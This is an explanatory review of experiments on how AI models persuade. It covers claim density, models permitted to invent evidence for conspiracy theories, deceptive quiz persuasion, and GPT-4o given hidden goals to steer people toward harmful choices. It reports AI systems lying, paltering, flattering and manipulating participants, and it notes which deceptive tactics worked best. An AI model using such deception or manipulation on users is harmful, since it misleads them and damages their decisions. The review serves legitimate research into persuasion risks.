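The strongest later evidence on the quantity of information comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with increasingly skilled human persuaders. All the models received the information prompt when they argued about policy. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

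The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the ten issues and researched them in advance.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To test whether these differences explained the gap, the researchers slowed some of the models to human speed and limited the length of their messages.

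The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers set a new target length each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the new target was (E − pM) / (1 − p). For example, if they wanted an average of 51 words and the first 40% of the data had averaged 60, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

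The limits removed the models' lead over the debaters. By then the debaters had also received about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The slowed models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed ones.

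Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed model, so the limits clearly caused the loss. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which fits the idea that information was responsible. But at 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have lowered persuasion by 7.5 points. The actual loss was smaller, which is another sign that additional claims bring diminishing returns.

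The limits affected more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slowed models' arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. They also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4. A partner who replies slowly, two sentences at a time, may be less persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts. The researchers tried to separate claims from length statistically and found that persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words. An experiment that varied the number of claims while holding length and speed fixed would give stronger evidence.

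A chatbot might have carried out the psychological strategies badly, so the human persuaders provide a useful comparison. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, on their partner's values or on open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a randomised test, but it gives no sign that stories and values work much better when they come from a person.

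The contests also provide evidence on whether inaccuracy is a by-product. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants also seemed largely unable to detect the errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

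Together with the earlier results, this suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. If so, including false claims would neither help nor hurt a persuader. But these results are correlations, and they come from conversations in which nobody else was present to challenge the persuader's claims.

In a follow-up with participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

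### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Information may be less useful for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who discussed a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions the most did not gain the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues, who draw on this work, report that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

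They therefore gave the model a narrower instruction for their own test of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. It competed against canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

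Participants also rated how their partner had tried to persuade them. The model scored higher than the canvassers on all seven approaches in the survey, including stirring their emotions, although it was instructed to give facts. Facts about a child whom a donation would help can themselves be moving. But the researchers point out that people who feel convinced may rate their partner higher on everything, so we can't tell from these scores whether emotion contributed to the donations.

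## Experiments in which models were allowed to lie

The fabrication test in the British study revealed little about lying, because the model made only slightly more false claims than usual. Models lied much more often in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), for which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The models argued for or against conspiracy theories, and most of those allowed to invent evidence could raise belief in a theory about as much as lower it. When the researchers restricted GPT-4o to accurate information, it lost most of its power to raise belief but kept nearly all of its power to lower it.

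### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 took part, so the results don't cover committed believers or firm sceptics. Half of them, chosen at random, talked with a model instructed to argue that the theory was true, and the rest talked with one instructed to argue that it was false. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

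The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that would comply with almost any request because extra training had removed its safeguards. Participants' belief in their theory started at about 55 points, then rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. The difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, produced similar changes (up 11.9, down 12.9). It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to.

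None of the experiments had a control group that received no persuasion. Earlier work with this method found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated topic with a model, but even a small drift would affect the comparison between how much persuasion raised ratings and how much it lowered them. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, persuasion in the first experiment raised them by 15.6 points and lowered them by 10.1. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups would be the same with or without this drift.

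Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of those participants moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Lies seem to have convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs almost completely. The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise that far.

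People did not trust AI less after the model misled them, at least before they learned what it had done. On a seven-point scale, their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points when the model argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. People also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that people saw it as an ally because it supported a belief they already found half plausible. However, the paper is inconsistent about these ratings, because the debunking model was rated better in the pooled analysis of all four experiments, but Costello and colleagues repeat in their discussion that the misleading model did better.

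### Restricting the model to the truth

The third experiment repeated the second, except that GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was instructed to argue accurately and truthfully while still trying to persuade. Below, a claim counts as false if an automated fact-checker scored it under 40 out of 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief, arguing for (points) | Fall in belief, arguing against (points) | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
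|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

This experiment provides the most direct evidence so far that false content itself persuades. The model had the same task with and without permission to lie, whereas the logical and deceptive prompts in Anthropic's 2024 test asked for different kinds of argument. Without that permission, the model still made nearly as many checkable claims per conversation (12.0 compared with 12.6) and wrote about as much (roughly 1,250 words), so a loss of detail can't easily explain the drop in persuasion. The instruction also didn't make GPT-4o a worse persuader in general, since its arguments against the theories remained about as effective.

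But the instruction also led GPT-4o not to try in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing the other side as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, or 0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6 points. Weighting the two groups by their share of conversations gives 0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points, close to the 4.6 that the researchers measured.

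Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to this non-compliance. By the estimate above, weaker arguments mattered at least as much, accounting for about 4.3 points (11.9 − 7.6) compared with about 3 for non-compliance. The 64% doesn't isolate the contribution of lies, though, because the model presumably complied more often when it had true evidence to work with, which would leave the easier theories in the comparison.

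The weaker arguments may also have differed in more than their facts. The instruction required logical accuracy as well as true claims, so it may have discouraged fallacies and made the arguments sound less certain.

The researchers also recruited the participants separately, and their average age was 48, compared with 59 in the second experiment. These differences probably explain little, because age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed and debunking worked about equally well on both groups. Still, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the truthful or the unrestricted model, and they label the whole third experiment exploratory.

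Another result suggests that the model did not persuade by lies alone, even when it was free to lie. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. These conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence in their favor.

A model can also mislead by choosing accurate but suggestive facts, a tactic researchers call paltering. Even under the truth rule, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false. About 94% of its supporting claims were not false by the researchers' standard, so checking each claim would not have prevented this.

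### Four newer models

The fourth experiment used four of the leading models at the time, with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. This is what happened when they had instructions to promote the theory:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
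| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 explicitly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people believed the theory less afterward. Its built-in safeguards worked much like the truth rule added in the third experiment. The other three models mostly complied.

Among those three, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims least often, about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro, and was at least as persuasive as the others. Three models differ in too many ways to establish a pattern, but there is no sign in these figures that a model becomes steadily more persuasive as it replaces more of its true claims with false ones.

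People were also more reluctant to repeat claims from the misleading models. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would publicly support the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok, the most effective promoters, raised it by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Changes in private belief ratings may therefore overstate how far a lie would spread.

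### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers, so the researchers could count how often persuasion made people right or wrong. Conspiracy theories, by contrast, have no answer key that participants would accept. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. On each question, a persuader tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

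In the first experiment, 888 people took the quiz alone, with a human persuader, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A follow-up tested DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Correct answers alone | With truthful persuasion | With deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

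People went along with Claude more often than with the paid humans, whether the answer being argued for was right (88.6% of the time versus 85.1%) or wrong (45.7% versus 35.4%). DeepSeek clearly outperformed humans only at deception, where people followed it 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for humans on the same types of question. The human figures come from the first experiment, so that comparison is not randomised.

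Both models were more effective when truthful than when deceptive, relative to how far accuracy could move in each direction. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so truthful persuasion could correct only the remaining 29.8%. Claude's truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points, removing 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41% of the errors. Its deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, which is a larger change but only 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22% of the correct answers. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek are 34% and 23%.

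The models' lead over humans shrank as the quiz went on. Claude's lead started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, while DeepSeek's started at 7 and fell by 0.8. The decline came mainly from deceptive attempts. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, but didn't decline significantly when it argued for the right one. Compliance with human persuaders didn't fall in either case.

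People seem to have trusted a model less after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite Claude's argument against it, they afterwards went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' repetitive phrasing also made them less persuasive over time.

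An exploratory analysis also examined whether features of the text could explain Claude's advantage. When all the features were considered together, only Claude's use of words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely", still accounted for part of the advantage. Such words may simply accompany other features of Claude's writing that produce the advantage.

### Which kinds of deception work

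"Deception" covers very different tactics. Of their eight strategies, Yeo and colleagues reported a significant advantage over facts only for manipulating information and exploiting uncertainty, and only when the argument opposed the reader's view. To build the list, people and language models examined 3,360 deceptive arguments, with no model analysing its own text. This produced 79 candidate strategies. Five experts discarded those that were not both persuasive and deceptive, merged the overlapping ones and grouped the rest by how they distort information:

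| Form of distortion | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Falsification (stating or implying something untrue) | Manipulating information; misusing authority |
| Concealment (hiding what matters) | Exploiting uncertainty; appealing to social norms |
| Equivocation (blurring or sidestepping the issue) | Fallacious reasoning; changing the subject; emotional manipulation; slanted framing |

Another group of about 60 people read arguments that combined manipulated information, emotional manipulation and slanted framing. The combination did no better than the strongest single strategy.

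Each participant read five arguments that supported their existing view and five that opposed it, and the opposing arguments generally moved them more. Arguments that used manipulated information moved readers in the intended direction in 35.2% of trials when they supported the reader's view, about half the rate when they opposed it. For arguments that exploited uncertainty, the rates were 28.2% when they supported the reader's view and 57.3% when they opposed it. Lies may work better on opponents, but the seven-point scale would produce some of this pattern by itself, because a reader who already answers 6 can move only one step further.

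The effect of a strategy also depended on the reader. People who cared little about a topic were more easily moved by emotional manipulation and slanted framing that opposed their view. People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were harder to move by framing or changing the subject. When participants explained why they had changed their minds, 52.8% said the argument felt like logical reasoning and 34.4% said it felt authoritative.

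Conversations may favour different tactics from single texts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which was allowed to give false information. In conversations where the participant initially disagreed, flattery and misleading statements were each associated with about 50% higher odds of persuasion. Appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade, which is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' experiment, where misused authority performed weakly.

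These are correlations, and the model might have flattered people who were already being persuaded. To reduce this problem, the researchers ran another analysis using only the model's first message and adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery in that first message still predicted success. The evidence on misleading statements is weaker, partly because the researchers often disagreed about which statements were misleading. When the model had to defend a wrong answer, 94% of conversations contained false statements, which left few without them for comparison.

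### What the listener already knows

Results from Jones and colleagues can help explain why some studies find an advantage for truth and others don't. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record of honesty could not bias the comparison. The models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. This gap was larger when participants had been more confident beforehand. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%.

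The gap grew mainly because people who were confident and right became harder to mislead. Knowing why an answer is correct helps people notice where an argument against it goes wrong. This is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' study, in which manipulated information had less effect on knowledgeable readers. It may also explain why people in the paid quiz, who knew about 70% of the answers, grew more wary of deceptive models as the quiz went on.

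Confidence in a correct answer only partly protected people from being talked out of it. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against the correct answer that each participant had been most confident in. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95%. Among participants who received no feedback on their answers, GPT-4.5 still persuaded more than a third to abandon that answer.

Across that experiment, conversations arguing for the wrong answer succeeded in 42% of cases, while a bare message stating the same answer succeeded in 17%. An older study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found a similar effect. It showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements with GPT-3's verdicts on whether they were true. Wrong verdicts with an explanation changed beliefs more than either wrong verdicts alone or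 honest explanations did. Deceptive explanations were less credible when their premises did not support the verdict, so people can sometimes catch bad logic even when they can't check the facts.

### False conclusions and contested ones

A persuader gains most from lying when little real evidence supports its side. Standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence both for and against conspiracy theories, but only 4.5% of its claims against them were false. It had plenty of real evidence against the theories, so it was only slightly less persuasive when it wasn't allowed to lie. It needed invented evidence more when arguing for them.

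Contested questions are different because both sides may have good evidence. Someone who claims that hens in battery cages have ample room to spread their wings has to deny the facts about cage size, while someone who defends buying the eggs can cite low prices and injuries in free-range flocks. A rule against false statements would damage the first case much more. This may be one reason the British study of political issues found no clear benefit from inaccuracy. Lying may help more on contested questions about new technology, such as space tourism, where striking real statistics are scarce.

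### Correction and feedback

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its original level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below.

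These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, and the correcting model had the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions. The researchers had warned participants about the deception, and the persuader had no chance to reply. A debate opponent would have to expose the lie without that warning and while the other side could still reply.

People may not notice that a model keeps misleading them if no one corrects it. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue for the right answer to four questions in a row or for the wrong answer to all four, then argue for a wrong answer to a fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% of those it had not misled before and 21% of those it had on the fifth question. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not significant.

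In an earlier experiment with the same kind of feedback, participants recognised that the consistently wrong model was often wrong, but thought it about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead. Judges of a moral debate would have less information, because nobody could tell them afterwards which side had been right. They could still learn that a debater's factual claims were false if the opponent or someone else checked them.

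## What emotional wording adds to model-written arguments

An emotional description may contain no false claim, so if it misleads people, it must do so differently from an invented survey. Adding emotion to an argument seems to change its average persuasiveness only a little, but in one experiment it made bad reasoning harder to recognise.

### Counting moral and emotional words

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, went back to Anthropic's dataset and compared the arguments by Claude 3 Opus with the human-written ones. The two sets were about equally persuasive, so the question was whether they were also written in the same way. Four measures, all computed automatically, gave these averages:

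| Measure | What it captures | Human | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level | Years of schooling a reader needs | 12.16 | 13.26 |
| Perplexity | Variety of the vocabulary | 102.69 | 111.39 |
| Sentiment | Positive words minus negative words | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Moral language | Number of words linked to moral values | 9.91 | 12.09 |

Claude's arguments were harder to read and used more moral language. The difference in sentiment was not significant.

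A standard formula gives the reading level: 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. Sentences about three words longer would be enough to produce the 1.1-year gap. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the word frequencies. A text that used 111 different words equally often would have a perplexity of 111.

The other two measures use word lists. A sentiment list gives each emotional word a positive or negative score, and the program adds up the scores. Suppose "love" counts as +3 and "cruel" as −3. Then "It is cruel to cage an animal you claim to love" scores 0, the same as a sentence about the cage's dimensions. The method measures whether a text is positive or negative on balance, so it can't show how emotional the text is. The scores support only the finding that both sets were slightly positive overall, which is not enough for Carrasco-Farré's conclusion that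 their emotional content did not differ.

A word list also misses emotion that no single word carries, as in the accusation "Your breakfast paid for that cage." The moral list, which covers values such as care and fairness and violations such as harm and cheating, also ignores context. It can count "protect" whether the writer wants to protect hens or passwords, and "harm" whether the writer alleges harm or denies it. Longer texts also tend to contain more listed words.

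The study's sample is smaller than its reported 1,251 participants suggest, because that figure counts individual ratings and about three people rated each argument. Claude's 672 ratings cover only 224 texts (56 claims × 4 prompts). Every word count in the study is a multiple of three, which suggests that it counted each text once per reader. If so, its margins of error are too narrow by a factor of about √3, or 1.7. The overall gap in moral language, 2.18, would still exceed its corrected margin of about 1.3 (0.74 × 1.7). Claude also used more words about care, but that gap of 0.45 would be smaller than its corrected margin of about 0.57.

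Claude used more moral language than people did under all four of Anthropic's prompts, including the one that asked for logical reasoning. Moral vocabulary may therefore be part of how the model usually writes rather than a persuasive tactic. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by comparing human and AI text. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), for example, compares persuasive texts on 196 linguistic features but does not separate features of persuasion from general differences in style.

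Carrasco-Farré's analysis also does not show that the moral words persuaded anyone. In the British study, models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy.

### How the request changes the style

Models asked for an emotional argument use more emotional words, but they also use more of the words that researchers treat as signs of reasoning. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argue about subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and climate change. One prompt asked for emotional arguments, another for rational ones, and a baseline prompt just for arguments that would change someone's mind. A program called LIWC then calculated the percentage of words in categories such as anxiety, anger, insight and certainty.

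Under the emotional prompt, up to 11% of a model's words were emotionally coloured. Yet this prompt also produced the highest scores in nearly every category the researchers chose to represent rational persuasion. The main exception was causal words, which 10 of the 12 models used more often under the rational or baseline prompt.

The researchers infer that emotional prompts can still produce complex rational arguments. A simpler explanation is that the word categories don't measure reasoning. The sentence "I know you love your family, and I think you would do anything for them" contains "know" and "think", which count as signs of thought in such lists, but it gives no argument. Causal words such as "because" are probably a better sign that a text gives reasons.

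Also unexpectedly, anger words were more common under the rational prompt than under the emotional one. The emotional prompt mostly produced a warmer tone and more words for anxiety and sadness.

Four researchers also checked 517 of the replies for six classic techniques of social influence. Under the rational prompt, most models cited authorities and pointed out that other people agreed. Under the emotional prompt, they more often appealed to the listener's past commitments and tried to be likeable. One Claude model produced no emotional replies.

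The emotional and rational prompts included the listener's gender and a personality trait, but the baseline prompt did not, so only the comparison between the emotional and rational prompts is a fair test of the wording. The study did not test the arguments on readers, so it provides no evidence about which style was more persuasive.

Newer models still tend to give reasons when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, based on questions posted on Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, labelled the persuasion techniques and found a logical appeal in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of popular human replies to the same posts. Appeals to negative emotion were about 10 percentage points more common in the human replies.

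When the conversation was about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. A model's style on policy questions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would discuss a personal moral problem.

### Readers of a neutral text

Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, analysed model-written text and surveyed its readers. In April 2025, 62 master's students in Rome pasted a fixed request into ChatGPT. Half asked for an argument on whether to encourage using robots to care for elderly people, and half asked for one on whether a four-day week raises productivity. All the texts argued in favour.

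The texts on robots were nearly interchangeable. Most had six paragraphs that stated a thesis, gave benefits, raised and dismissed objections, and repeated the thesis. The language was neutral, and most of its metaphors were so worn that readers would hardly notice them. When a text raised the objection that robots might dehumanise care, it often called for balance without giving a real answer.

More than half of those who read about robots said they now saw more benefits, but most did not become less concerned. Nine reported fewer concerns, 14 reported no change and 7 reported more. Among those who read about the four-day week, 9 reported fewer concerns, 19 reported no change and 3 reported more. Raffini and colleagues suggest that people resist persuasion on ethical matters.

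The numbers are too small to establish a difference between the topics, and the study had no control group. The texts may also have introduced some readers to objections they hadn't considered. Because every text was neutral, the study can't show whether an emotional text would have calmed these worries or made them worse.

### The same argument with more or less emotion

To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers need two versions of an argument that differ in little else. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used GPT-4o to produce them. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English or German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to evoke less emotion and the neutral one to evoke more. Readers rated a sample of the rewrites 4.5 out of 5 on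 average for preserving the content.

People judged which of two arguments was more convincing, first with both in their original form and then with one or both rewritten. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because that would have made the purpose of the test obvious and encouraged them to judge by their opinions about whether emotion belongs in an argument.

Changing the emotion left the verdict the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, whether emotion helped or hurt an argument depended on the material. In parliamentary debates, it helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger think these topics called for more factual evidence.

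Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, since people who compare the same two similar arguments twice don't always give the same answer. The difference between the number of changes in each direction is therefore more informative than the total. The readers judged how convincing an argument was, and they may have found one convincing without changing their own opinion.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites studies by Simchon and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues in which emotionally framed messages appeared less persuasive than logical ones.

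### Hidden goals and psychological tactics

Emotional pressure might matter more in a conversation about a personal decision. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o:

- **Neutral:** the model tried to help the user.
- **Manipulative:** the model had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option.
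- **Manipulative with tactics:** the model had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to either financial or emotional decisions. These labels describe the decisions, not the model's style. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication or clothes. The emotional ones were about dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself. People rated the options, talked with the model for at least ten turns and rated them again.

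| Change in the preferred option | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, shift to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, shift to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

A harmful shift could be a move from the good option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another. Adding the people who preferred a harmful option throughout gives the share who ended up with a harmful preference. For financial decisions, this share was about 52% with the neutral model and 85% with the manipulative one. For emotional decisions, it was 34% and 63%.

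The hidden goal had a large effect, but adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. This resembles the result on policy questions in Akbulut and colleagues' study, where explicit instructions to manipulate produced more manipulative cues but not significantly more changes of mind. However, Sabour and colleagues' test could easily have missed a moderate effect of the tactics in either direction. With about 114 financial decisions per version, the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative models is roughly 13 percentage points, and accounting for the fact that each person made three decisions would widen it.

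Both manipulative models could also appeal to emotion, so comparing them does not test emotion against no emotion. The model without the list was free to flatter people or make them feel guilty, and it had instructions to reason about their emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities. The researchers counted tactics only for the model with the list, which appealed to pleasant feelings more often than unpleasant ones. In emotional decisions, 45.8% of its replies linked the harmful option to pleasure or reward, while 5.1% used guilt. In financial decisions, the figures were 29.8% and 2.4%. It fabricated information in fewer than 4% of its replies in either setting.

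Most people who talked to a manipulative model still found it helpful. In the financial conversations, 13.2% of people with the manipulative model said, unprompted, that it seemed to be trying to influence them, compared with 28.9% of people whose model also had the list. The difference isn't statistically significant, but obvious tactics may make some people suspicious.

The decisions were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences, and the models had access to the user's personality traits. The products also had no brand names, so people had little to judge them by except the description and the model's advice.

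### Emotional wording and missed fallacies

None of these experiments tested whether emotion makes it harder to notice that an argument is bad. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, did so with 200 short arguments that contained a known fallacy. There were five types:

- generalising from too little evidence
- attacking the speaker instead of the argument
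- appealing to popularity
- mistaking one event for the cause of another
- assuming the conclusion

One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, which is an appeal to popularity. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room, which made the argument more charming but no better reasoned.

Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, produced 800 rewrites by adding a personal story, adding a vivid image, or inserting emotionally loaded words into the existing sentences. Three people then read each argument, named the fallacy if they saw one, rated how convincing the argument was, and reported their strongest emotion.

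Readers saw a fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the rewritten ones. Their ability to name the right type of fallacy fell further. Their F1 score, averaged over the types, was 0.563 for the originals and about 0.48 for the rewrites, a relative loss of 14.5%. The score for each type combines two percentages. For example, if readers catch 50% of the circular arguments, and 75% of the arguments they call circular are circular, the score is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.6.

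All 12 combinations of model and method scored lower than the original arguments. Loaded words lowered the score most for three of the four models, although they added the least text. A story or an image usually leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words are mixed into the reasoning.

Some of the loss may come from changes to the reasoning rather than from emotion. In an earlier check on a sample of rewrites, the models preserved the original reasoning in only 89% of cases. If a rewrite turns one fallacy into another, a reader who correctly names the new fallacy is marked wrong because the label still names the original. The researchers reduced this problem by dropping the method that most often changed the reasoning and keeping the models that preserved it best, but some altered arguments probably remained.

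The test also included no sound arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether emotion made readers less discerning or just more lenient. If readers had also accepted 5 percentage points more of the sound arguments when these were emotional, the fall from 91% to 86% would reflect greater leniency towards all arguments. However, leniency alone would not explain why readers confused one type of fallacy with another.

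### Fear, sadness and enjoyment

Readers' performance varied with the emotion they reported feeling:

| Emotion the reader felt | F1 score for naming the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 |
| Anger | 0.501 |
| Surprise | 0.464 |
| Disgust | 0.461 |
| None | 0.437 |
| Sadness | 0.337 |
| Fear | 0.283 |

Readers who felt fear did significantly worse than those who felt nothing (p = 0.023), and the result for sadness was close to significant (p = 0.054). Fear, sadness and enjoyment were associated with higher convincingness ratings, while anger and disgust were associated with lower ones. Chen, Greschner and colleagues propose that enjoyment might make people more receptive while leaving their judgement intact, whereas fear and sadness might convince them by impairing it.

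This is a much weaker result than the overall loss, because the researchers could not randomly assign what people felt. They had asked the models for particular emotions, but in the earlier check people recognised a different emotion from the intended one in 74% of cases. The comparison therefore uses the emotion each reader reported, and the cause could run the other way, because someone who fails to notice that a warning rests on a fallacy has more reason to be frightened by it. Fear was also the rarest emotion. With six emotions compared against "none", a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008.

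### Why the average can hide the damage

The rewrites were rated 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. Emotional wording would seem harmless on that measure alone.

But if emotional wording makes readers miss a few more fallacies, we should expect only a small rise in the average rating. Readers rated an argument about 0.9 standard deviations above average when they saw no fallacy in it and slightly below average when they did, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. If readers miss the fallacy in an extra 5 percentage points of arguments, the average should rise by about 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations, close to the observed 0.04. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different ways of combining the readers' answers. Most readers would be unaffected, while a few would go from rejecting an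 argument to finding it fairly convincing.

The experiment shows that the same rewriting can make people worse at identifying fallacies while barely raising the average rating. Nobody measured opinions before and after, so the idea that people who miss a fallacy then change their opinions is an inference. Causation may also run the other way, with people failing to look for a fallacy because they already like the conclusion.

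Applying the result to moral debates requires a further inference. The arguments were a sentence or two long and came from teaching materials about fallacies, and most readers gave them the lowest possible rating for convincingness. A subtle flaw in a long argument might be easier to hide. But a debate has an opponent who can point the flaw out, and no study covered here tested whether emotional wording still works after that.

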